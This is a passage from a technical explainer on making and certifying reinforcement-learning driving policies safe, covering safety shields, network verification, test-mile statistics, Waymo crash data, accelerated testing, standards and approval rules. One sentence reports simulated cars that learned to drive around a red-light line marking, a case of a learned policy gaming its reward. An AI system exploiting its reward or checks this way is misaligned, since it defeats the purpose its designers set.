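- **In a lane**, the car has to stay in the *invariably safe braking set*. This contains the combinations of position and speed from which it can stop behind every vehicle ahead, given where those vehicles might go.
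- **At a junction**, the car must not be in an area where its path crosses another vehicle's at any time when that vehicle could have reached it.

The policy normally gets a new list of allowed manoeuvres every 0.4 seconds. If no manoeuvre passes the safety check, the car executes the emergency ending of the last approved path, which the layer has already checked. As in RSS, each safe step therefore guarantees that a safe response is available at the next.

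The team used about 4,800 scenarios from three junctions in Aachen, Germany, with 30% kept for testing. They also trained policies with only one of the checks or neither. Each cell gives the share of test scenarios in which the car reached its goal, then the share in which it caused a collision:

| Safety checks | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
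| Lane only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Junction only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both | 29.9% / 0% | 25.3% / 0% | 28.8% / 0% |

With both checks, the car caused no collisions in training or testing, but it reached its goal in less than a third of the scenarios. The junction check accounts for most of the drop in goals reached. It does not include the traffic rules, so it must allow for a car on a side road entering at any moment, even if that car should give way. Krasowski and colleagues expect adding the rules to help.

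The lane check alone made the policy safer and more successful at two junctions, which suggests that removing bad actions can help a policy learn. At Heckstraße, the policy did slightly worse on both measures with the check, so the check does not always help.

The guarantee does not cover all the conditions of real city driving. The experiments had no pedestrians, cyclists or hidden vehicles, and the policy received exact positions. They also excluded scenarios that began in an unsafe state or with another vehicle suddenly appearing nearby, as well as a fourth junction where the shielded car mostly stood still. The proof assumes that no vehicle accelerates or brakes at more than 8 m/s², and the results don't count collisions caused by other vehicles.

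### SECRM-2D: limiting speed at every step

Shi, Smirnov and colleagues (2024), in *SECRM-2D*, designed a controller for motorways that loses much less progress. It calculates the highest speed at which the car could still stop if the vehicle ahead braked suddenly:

v_safe = −bt/2 + √[(bt/2)² − 2b(tv/2 − v_f²/(2B) − g + ε)]

Here v is the car's current speed, g is the gap to the vehicle ahead, and ε is the gap that should remain after both have stopped, typically 2 metres. The other symbols mean the same as in the RSS formula, except that b and B are now the two cars' maximum braking rates.

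The policy learns with DDPG and outputs a number between −3 and 3. The controller scales this number to an acceleration, where −3 means full braking and 3 means the highest acceleration that the formula allows. Every output is therefore within the limit, and no separate shield has to correct it. The controller also blocks a lane change if the gap to the vehicle ahead or behind in the new lane is too small.

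The team simulated a circular road and a motorway junction near Toronto. On the circular road, SECRM-2D never crashed, while a PPO policy with a collision penalty crashed in 3% of normal tests and 21% of emergency-braking tests. SECRM-2D averaged 32.5 m/s in normal traffic, compared with 27.5 m/s for IDM with a standard lane-changing rule. On the motorway it never crashed either, but it failed to merge in 13% of merging tests.

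Some of the paper's comparisons may be unreliable. A rule-based controller with similar distance limits crashed in 12% of the motorway emergency-braking tests, and the paper does not explain why. Three competitors' results in the merging test are also identical, to the last digit, to their results in an overtaking test. One set may be a copying error, though this would not affect SECRM-2D's own crash rate.

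Shi and colleagues acknowledge that SECRM-2D avoids crashes "given accurate estimates of reaction times and braking rates". The following gap depends heavily on these values. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and equal braking rates, the formula lets a car at 14 m/s settle 3.4 metres behind another. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower at only 4 m/s², the gap grows to 15.7 metres.

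A distance rule must also cover cases in which no action restores a safe gap. Yan and colleagues train Q-networks for motorway driving and use a table to block unsafe actions. The table forbids holding speed when only the vehicle ahead is too close. But if the vehicle behind is also too close and the car cannot safely change lanes, the table labels holding speed as safe. RSS avoids this conflict between the front and rear gaps by never making the front car responsible for the gap behind it.

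### Proving something about the network

*Neural-network verification* aims to prove a statement about the network itself, which shields do not examine. The statement has the form "for every input in this set, the output is in that set".

Suppose a tiny network computes h = max(0, 2v − g) from the car's speed v and the gap g, then brakes at 0.3h. If v is between 13 and 14 m/s and g is between 8 and 10 metres, h must be between 16 and 20, so the braking is between 4.8 and 6 m/s². This proves that the network brakes at more than 4 m/s² for every speed and gap in those ranges, even though testing could not cover them all.

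In a larger network, such bounds become looser through the layers because the simple calculation ignores how the units depend on each other. An exact method has to consider whether each max(0, ·) unit is on or off. With 300 undecided units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, although good algorithms rule out most of them in groups.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 such units. Tools have since handled far larger networks, and the 2022 verification competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on the range of inputs a proof must cover. Proving that slight changes to one image leave a large network's answer unchanged can be feasible, though a proof covering every traffic situation may be infeasible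 even for a small network. Policies trained in PufferDrive are modest in size, but their 1,848 inputs can describe an enormous number of situations.

For a privileged policy, engineers can at least write a useful property, such as "if the RSS gap is too small, brake at 4 m/s² or more". If the policy were proven to satisfy this property, the RSS proof would then guarantee safe following. A shield is simpler because it can enforce the same rule without any analysis of the network.

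For a policy that drives from camera images, "do not hit a pedestrian" cannot be written directly as a condition on pixels. The condition would have to identify every image with a pedestrian in the car's path, in any clothes, posture, weather and light. A formula that did this would already be a perfect pedestrian detector. The condition would also have to relate the image to distances and speeds, because whether the car hits someone depends on what happens over the next few seconds.

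Verification tools usually take a labelled image and allow each pixel to change slightly. They can show that faint noise will not stop the car from braking for the pedestrian in that image. If the pedestrian moves a metre to the left, many pixels change by more than the allowed amount, so the proof does not cover the new image. Engineers could instead prove a property for every image that a simulator can draw, but whether the proof applied to real driving would depend on how closely the simulator matches a real camera.

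### What the guarantees assume, and what they cost

RSS and the related distance rules need measurements and predictions that a real car can get wrong. The RSS example shows how much each one matters:

| Change to the example at 14 m/s | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 25.2 m |
| The car in front can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 27.6 m |
| The car in front is travelling at 12 m/s, not 14 | 28.4 m |
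| The reaction takes 1 second, not 0.5 | 39.4 m |
| The following car can brake at only 2 m/s², not 4 | 55.2 m |

The shield can allow for small measurement errors by keeping a few extra metres of distance, but it cannot brake for a pedestrian the sensors miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object. If each system missed one object in 10,000 and their failures were independent, both would miss the same object only once in 100 million. Fog or darkness could make them fail together, however.

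RSS can be used to prove that a car will not cause a collision, even if others make reasonable mistakes. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that proving there will be no collisions at all requires every road user to meet the constraints, not just the car. For example, a shielded car can still be hit by a driver who runs a red light.

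**Vehicle dynamics.** The RSS formulas describe motion along and across a lane with simple equations. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal study of RSS, notes that these lane coordinates leave out the road's geometry. The formulas also take the available braking as given. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) warns that the safe distance on an icy hill is very different from that on a flat, dry road. Few people would want to use a car that kept the icy-hill distance everywhere.

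That paper suggests dividing driving conditions into narrow ranges and proving safety separately for each. The car could then keep a shorter distance on dry roads. But it would have to recognise when the road became slippery, and a mistake would invalidate the proof.

How much progress the car loses depends on what it has to assume. At 14 m/s, a lane carries about 1,700 cars an hour if the cars are 5 metres long and keep 25-metre gaps, and about 3,400 if they keep 10-metre gaps. In dense traffic, other drivers may also move into a 25-metre gap, and the car then has to fall back. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests, the full safety layer lowered the share of goals reached by 19 to 46 percentage points. SECRM-2D lost far less, but it drove on motorways, where it did not have to predict whether a car on a side road would pull out or a pedestrian would step off the kerb.

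## Why is it hard to certify such a policy?

Certifying a driving policy means convincing someone outside the company that built it that the car is safe enough for public roads. Deaths per mile are so rare that no affordable amount of test driving can show this before the car goes on sale. For other complex machines, regulators also rely on evidence that engineers specified, built and checked each part correctly, but nobody specifies the individual weights of a neural network.

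### The arithmetic of test driving

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so R = 1 − F is the chance of a mile without one. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. If a car exactly as dangerous as human drivers had only a 5% chance of getting that far, a fleet that does so has shown with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous. For any confidence level C,

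C = 1 − Rⁿ, so n = ln(1 − C)/ln(R)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, and for such a small F the logarithm of 1 − F is almost exactly −F. The fleet must therefore drive 3.00/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

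The newest official rate is 1.02 for the first half of 2026, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. It raises the distance to 294 million miles, because showing that a policy matches a lower rate takes more miles. But the full-year rate may be higher. The rate for the first half of 2025 was 1.05, while the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole year. At 1.10, the distance is 272 million miles, almost the same as in 2016.

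All these distances assume that nobody dies. If one person does, the fleet needs about 431 million miles to support the same claim at the 2025 rate, and with two deaths it needs 572 million. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distances for more demanding claims:

| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than that of human drivers, if it has no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
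| What its rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Its rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The second row follows from how much counts vary by chance. A count of x events has a standard deviation of about √x, so measuring a rate to within 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 events, and observing 96 deaths takes 8.8 billion miles. The third row also requires the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate, instead of 20%, takes 215 billion miles.

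Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about either deaths or injuries. The 3.9 million miles for injuries is a lower bound that assumes the cars never injure anyone. Showing that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers takes an impractical distance unless they are at least about 25% safer. Kalra and Paddock call the distances in the table optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as a known constant. But drivers do not report every crash, and the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013, largely because cars improved.

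### What retraining does to old evidence

The formula uses the same R for every mile. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini as pointing out that the inference assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. A company breaks this assumption when it retrains its policy or expands to a new city.

Suppose a company retrains its policy after every 50 million miles. If one version drives that far without a death, the company can be only 42% confident that the version's death rate is at or below the human rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles. At 95% confidence, it could claim only that the rate is below 6.0, more than five times the human rate. The versions could together drive the required 272 million miles without any one of them coming close to that distance.

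Miles driven by the old version are still some evidence about the new one if the two drive much alike, but the company has to show that they do. That is hard to show because retraining can change every weight at once, whereas a programmer who edits one rule in a conventional planner can often identify which situations the edit affects. When CLEAR trained its camera policy further with reward, the policy's overall score on short routes rose slightly while its score on traffic signs fell by almost 15 points. A company can catch such losses by rerunning a fixed set of simulated tests on each version, but only in situations that the tests include.

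### Simulated kilometres and human kilometres

Simulation is a cheap way to accumulate distance. GIGAFLOW's self-play policy drove more than 3 million km between incidents, which seems far better than human driving. Putting several published rates into the same unit shows why such comparisons mislead:

| Driver and setting | What counts as an event | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|
| GIGAFLOW among copies of itself | A simulated incident | More than 3 million km |
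| American drivers, 2013 | A reported crash | 0.85 million km |
| American drivers, 2013 | A reported injury | 2.1 million km |
| American drivers, 2025 | A death | 146 million km |
| Human drivers where Waymo operates | Involvement in an injury crash, adjusted for underreporting | 0.43 million km |

The human figures alone differ by a factor of more than 300, depending on which events are counted and on which roads. A simulator records every contact, however light, while police records miss many scrapes. GIGAFLOW's simulator also does not model injuries, so its figure cannot be compared with the injury or death rates.

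GIGAFLOW's policy also encountered only copies of itself in simulation and never had to interpret a camera image. Using its simulated failure rate to estimate its failure rate on real roads would require knowing how often each problem the simulation omits occurs and how the policy would respond.

### What evidence from a real fleet looks like

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best public example of evidence from real roads. Waymo trains its driving system only partly with reinforcement learning, so the crash record is evidence about the complete vehicle and service, not about reinforcement learning.

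By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the five areas the company analyses. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over that distance, these rates correspond to about 182 crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers. Given random variation in a count of 182, the true Waymo rate would be between about 0.58 and 0.78 per million miles, far below the human rate.

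The evidence on severe crashes is based on fewer cases but still strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) puts the difference at 55 crashes. These figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be 85% below the human benchmark.

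Waymo's fleet has not yet driven far enough to measure its death rate. It has driven almost exactly the 272 million miles in the updated RAND calculation, but that distance is enough only if there are no deaths, and even then it supports only the weakest claim. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones. At the current pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet would take 44 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure a death rate to within 20%.

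#### How the benchmark affects the result

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police records and estimates of traffic in the counties where it operates. It excludes motorways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault. The human benchmark counts crashed vehicles, so a collision between two cars counts twice, which is appropriate if either car could have been a Waymo.

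Police records miss many minor injuries. Waymo therefore assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, which raises the human rate by a factor of 1/0.68, or 1.47. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%. Waymo makes no correction for crashes in which an airbag opened, and its reduction in those crashes is also 82% in the data to March 2026.

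The percentage reduction in a single city depends heavily on the human benchmark. In the same data, Waymo had 0.91 injury crashes per million miles in Los Angeles, against a human benchmark of 2.42, and 0.70 in San Francisco, against 7.25. The reduction was 62% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, and most of that difference comes from the benchmarks.

The reduction in injury crashes also varies by crash type. El Español reports that Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against about 404 expected from human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 73 injury crashes up to March against an expected 139, and these made up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A car cannot always prevent the driver behind from hitting it, although braking unusually hard or unexpectedly can make that more likely.

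#### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports that Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own result, but that its overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

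In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics also object that the comparison uses average human traffic, which includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. This matters for judging the learned policy, but much less for judging whether a Waymo ride is safer than the driving it replaces. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also ignores the time of day, although late-night driving is riskier.

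Raw crash counts are even harder to interpret. Infobae cites 797 crashes reported to the federal government in six months, but the reporting rule covers any physical contact. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The federal rule also changed in June 2025 (Waymo 2025, release notes), so totals from before and after may not be comparable. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, told the press that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

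Combining years of driving also hides differences between software versions. Subtracting Waymo's March figures from its June figures isolates the latest quarter, assuming that Waymo did not revise its earlier crash data. In that quarter, the cars had about 26 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.5 per million. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 per million. One quarter of data is enough to show that the rate is still far below the human benchmark, but not whether the newest software is better or worse than earlier versions.

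Fleet data has one more limit as a basis for approval, which is that it arrives after the cars are already on the road.

### Making rare events happen more often in tests

Accelerated testing tries to produce such evidence earlier. Its simplest form, *importance sampling*, oversamples dangerous scenes and corrects for it, as a simulator can also do in training. If f(x) is the probability of scenario x in real traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate over N tests is

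p̂ = (1/N) Σ crash(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where crash(xᵢ) is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind one parked van in 50,000, and the car hits one in 20 of those pedestrians. The crash rate is then one per million vans. Measuring it with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, and so about 100 million simulated vans. If a pedestrian instead steps out in half of the tests, 4,000 tests produce about 100 crashes, which makes the test 25,000 times faster. Weighting each crash by (1/50,000)/(1/2) = 1/25,000 corrects for the extra pedestrians, so the estimate is (100/4,000)/25,000, again one per million.

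The estimated crash rate depends directly on f, the assumed rate at which pedestrians step out from behind vans. If they step out from behind one van in 10,000, the true crash rate is five times higher than the estimate, and more testing in the same simulator would not reveal the error. The estimate also leaves out any danger that the test never includes.

*Adaptive stress testing*, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance software, looks for failures instead of estimating their rate. An adversary controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as a pedestrian's movements and sensor noise. It earns reward for causing a crash and loses reward for using unlikely disturbances, so it searches for the most probable route to failure. Suppose three disturbances in a row, each with a probability of 0.1, cause one crash, and a single disturbance with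 a probability of 0.00001 causes another. Their total log probabilities are −6.9 and −11.5, so the adversary earns more reward for the first crash.

Engineers learn from an adversarial search which weakness to fix first. But a search that finds no crash does not prove that none exists, because the adversary may have learned badly.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) combines a learned adversary with importance sampling. The method trains the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at the right moments, while the car under test keeps its own driving system. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles here because almost every step of normal traffic is harmless and adds only noise to the update. The team therefore removed the steps that could not affect safety from the training data and joined up the rest.

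Researchers tested a real automated car on a closed track while a computer added simulated vehicles to what the car perceived. They report that this evaluated safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. A speed-up of that size would cut RAND's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000.

That conversion is only an illustration, because the speed-up holds for crash rates in the team's traffic model, while death rates also depend on speed, seat belts and the victims' ages. The weights come from a model of how often human drivers make each manoeuvre, based on recorded traffic. These recordings contain few examples of the behaviour that matters most here, such as a driver braking hard for no reason. The result can also depend heavily on the simulated drivers. One self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions among simple rule-based cars as among copies of itself.

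Simulated vehicles on a test track also leave much of the camera system untested. A policy that drives from images must be tested on realistic images of the rare event. Otherwise it may pass because the simulator draws pedestrians more clearly than a camera would show them at dusk. Validating such a policy therefore includes validating the simulator, usually by running the same manoeuvres in the simulator and in a real vehicle and checking that the results agree. This is easier for common manoeuvres than for crashes, which are too dangerous to reproduce on a road.

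### What the safety standards ask for

Engineers do not normally prove that a brake controller is safe by driving it for 275 million miles. They follow standards that govern how a company identifies dangers, writes requirements and collects evidence. Four are especially relevant to automated driving:

| Standard | What it covers | Where a learned policy strains it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Danger from faults in electronics and software | No written requirement corresponds to an individual weight |
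| ISO 21448 | Danger from a system that works as designed but not well enough | Nobody can list every situation the policy might misjudge |
| UL 4600 | The complete safety case for an autonomous product | The argument needs evidence about behaviour that engineers cannot fully explain |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles | A reinforcement learner generates its own training data |

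**ISO 26262** begins with hazards, such as the brakes failing to respond. Engineers rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. The ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level* from A to D, with D the strictest. The company then breaks each safety goal into requirements for individual parts, and links each requirement to the design that meets it and the tests that check it.

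The code that runs a neural network can satisfy much of this, because it multiplies and adds numbers, and engineers can specify and check those operations. But the driving behaviour lies in the weights, which have no requirements of their own. Test coverage also loses its value. In ordinary software, it shows engineers which lines their tests have not run. In many networks, a single image runs nearly every line, but testing that image reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next one.

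Taking away the driver makes the ratings stricter as well, because nobody in the car can be expected to control the hazard.

**ISO 21448** covers the *safety of the intended functionality*. A camera policy that mistakes sunlight on the road for an obstacle may have no fault as ISO 26262 defines it, since every component works as designed. ISO 21448 classifies situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Developers look for hazardous situations, improve the system and gather evidence that the remaining unknown hazards pose an acceptable risk.

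The last step is the hardest to support. The *Good–Turing estimate*, a statistical method, gives some idea of how much remains undiscovered. If 40 kinds of hazard have each turned up exactly once in a million kilometres, then about 40 new kinds should turn up in the next million. But the estimate assumes that the roads stay the same, and it doesn't measure how severe the new hazards will be. A policy trained by reward can also create hazards of its own. The Tartu cars, for example, learned to drive around the simulated line marking a red light.

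UL 4600 requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It does not prescribe a design, a test distance or a maximum crash rate. The developer has to state each claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and consider long lists of possible hazards and weaknesses in the argument. An independent assessor reviews the result, and after release the developer keeps checking whether the assumptions hold.

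This suits a learned policy better than a list of prescribed tests does, but the flexibility also means that a persuasive document can rest on a weak assumption, such as that the simulator is realistic. Assessors need enough expertise and access to notice.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. It extends the two other ISO documents to machine learning. Under it, developers set safety requirements for the learned component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, analyse errors that could lead to harm, and monitor the component in use.

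Data requirements are easiest to apply to a fixed set of labelled images. In reinforcement learning, the data depends on what the policy does, and PPO discards each batch after using it. GIGAFLOW's training covered 1.6 billion km, more than anyone could inspect. An assessor would therefore have to examine the simulator, maps, reward and range of simulated drivers that produced the data. The developer would also have to keep the exact version of each, along with the random seeds, for anyone to try to reproduce a training run.

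### From a crash back to its cause

After a crash, an investigator wants to know what went wrong and whether a proposed repair will prevent a recurrence. With a rule-based planner, the investigator may find in the log that a threshold was too low, but in a network, millions of weights contribute to one steering angle. The survey *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) describes lack of transparency as a safety problem for end-to-end systems and discusses partial remedies, such as having the network produce maps of where it rates driving as risky. Such a map may help an investigator see that the network overlooked a cyclist, though perhaps not why.

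Some failures can be traced to causes outside the network. When Osiński and colleagues' car drove over a real kerb, the team traced this to a reference path that crossed the kerb in simulation. They could correct the path and train again. It is harder to show that the new policy no longer makes this mistake anywhere and has not developed another fault. If the failure is rare, showing this again requires testing for rare events.

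### How vehicle approval works

None of the main approval systems requires a mathematical proof about a network's weights. They differ mostly in who examines the evidence and when.

At WP.29, a United Nations forum, governments write vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, covers some cars that drive themselves on motorways. A broader regulation on automated driving systems, with a target adoption date of June 2026, is based on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests on tracks and roads, and reporting after release. New UN regulations normally take legal force about six months after adoption, so even if this one were adopted on schedule, it would apply only from about the start of 2027.

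A separate UN regulation on software updates affects retraining. The manufacturer has to identify whether an update changes anything the approval covers and, if it does, get the authority's agreement before installing it. For a retrained policy, the manufacturer would have to show which driving behaviour has changed, which is difficult to establish.

**The European Union** requires *type approval*, meaning that an authority examines a design before the company sells vehicles built to it. Regulation 2022/1426 created a route for fully automated vehicles, originally limited to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The company has to show that the vehicle is safe across the conditions in which it will operate, and the authority audits the company's evidence and tests the vehicle. The regulation mentions an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

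Demonstrating that target with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 25 miles per hour, this is 750 million miles, almost three times Waymo's published total. The authority therefore has to rely on arguments, audits and simulation as well as road tests. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves such vehicles to vehicle law instead of adding a separate approval for the network.

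The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024. The Act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as *careful and competent human drivers*, a higher standard than the average driver meets, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It also makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027 and to pilot taxi-like services earlier. The legal standard does not mention neural networks, so the detailed rules have to specify what evidence a learned policy needs.

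It is also difficult to measure how safely a careful and competent driver drives, because crash records do not separate the distance driven by careful people from that driven by everyone else. Waymo notes this limitation in explaining why its own benchmark includes all drivers.

**The United States** does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover brakes, lights, crash protection and the like, but include no general test of how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. A vehicle without a steering wheel or other required equipment may need an exemption, and some states, including California, issue their own permits for driverless testing and service. The American system therefore relies much more on evidence from cars already in use.

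### Approving the car instead of the network

Assessing the whole car could avoid much of this difficulty, because the safety of passengers and pedestrians depends on the car as a whole. An authority can approve a car whose network it does not fully understand if other parts limit the harm the network can do. Certifiers in other fields accept an unreliable component if an independent one catches its errors.

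Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous action once every 10,000 km, and a separate checker misses one in 1,000 of these proposals. If the failures are independent, a dangerous action reaches the road once every 10 million km. A single test car can show that the policy makes dangerous proposals at most once every 10,000 km by driving only 30,000 km without one. Engineers can test the checker separately in many staged dangerous situations and prove some of its properties, as they do for a shield.

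The calculation changes if the policy and the checker rely on the same sensors. Suppose 1% of the dangerous proposals happen because the cameras miss something, and the checker misses it too. Dangerous actions then reach the road about once every 910,000 km, eleven times as often, even if the checker performs just as well on all other cases. A safety case built on separate layers therefore needs evidence that they fail independently. Waymo's validation layer, for example, may share some learned parts with the system it checks.

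The checker also helps only with the dangers it covers. It can enforce a following distance, but it has no simple rule for deciding whether a child on the pavement is about to run, or whether a driver's wave means "go". The more of these judgements the network makes alone, the more the safety case depends on evidence about the network, which brings back the original problems.

Limiting where and how the car drives also lightens that burden. A safety case for one district, in dry weather and at up to 50 km/h, has to cover fewer scenarios and less severe crashes. The company can then expand as evidence accumulates. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as they learn more. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the dilemma behind this approach. Allowing imperfect cars on the road might make them improve sooner and save more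 lives overall, but a crash caused by an immature system could turn the public against all of them.

A staged release can be more informative than the figures for deaths suggest, because injury crashes are much more common. The human benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so if a fleet drove about 800,000 miles without one, we could be 95% confident that its injury crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers. A small fleet could drive that far in months, although any injury crash would increase the distance needed. The same test for deaths would take about 340 times the distance. A regulator could require a fleet to repeat the injury test after each major retraining.

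Using injuries to predict deaths assumes that the ratio between them is roughly the same as in human driving. A learned policy might change that ratio by avoiding nearly all minor collisions but failing badly in a rare situation, such as a person lying in the road. Such a weakness would show up slowly in fleet data, perhaps only after someone had died, so that part of the safety case has to rest on staged tests, which can catch the weakness only if someone thought to include that situation.
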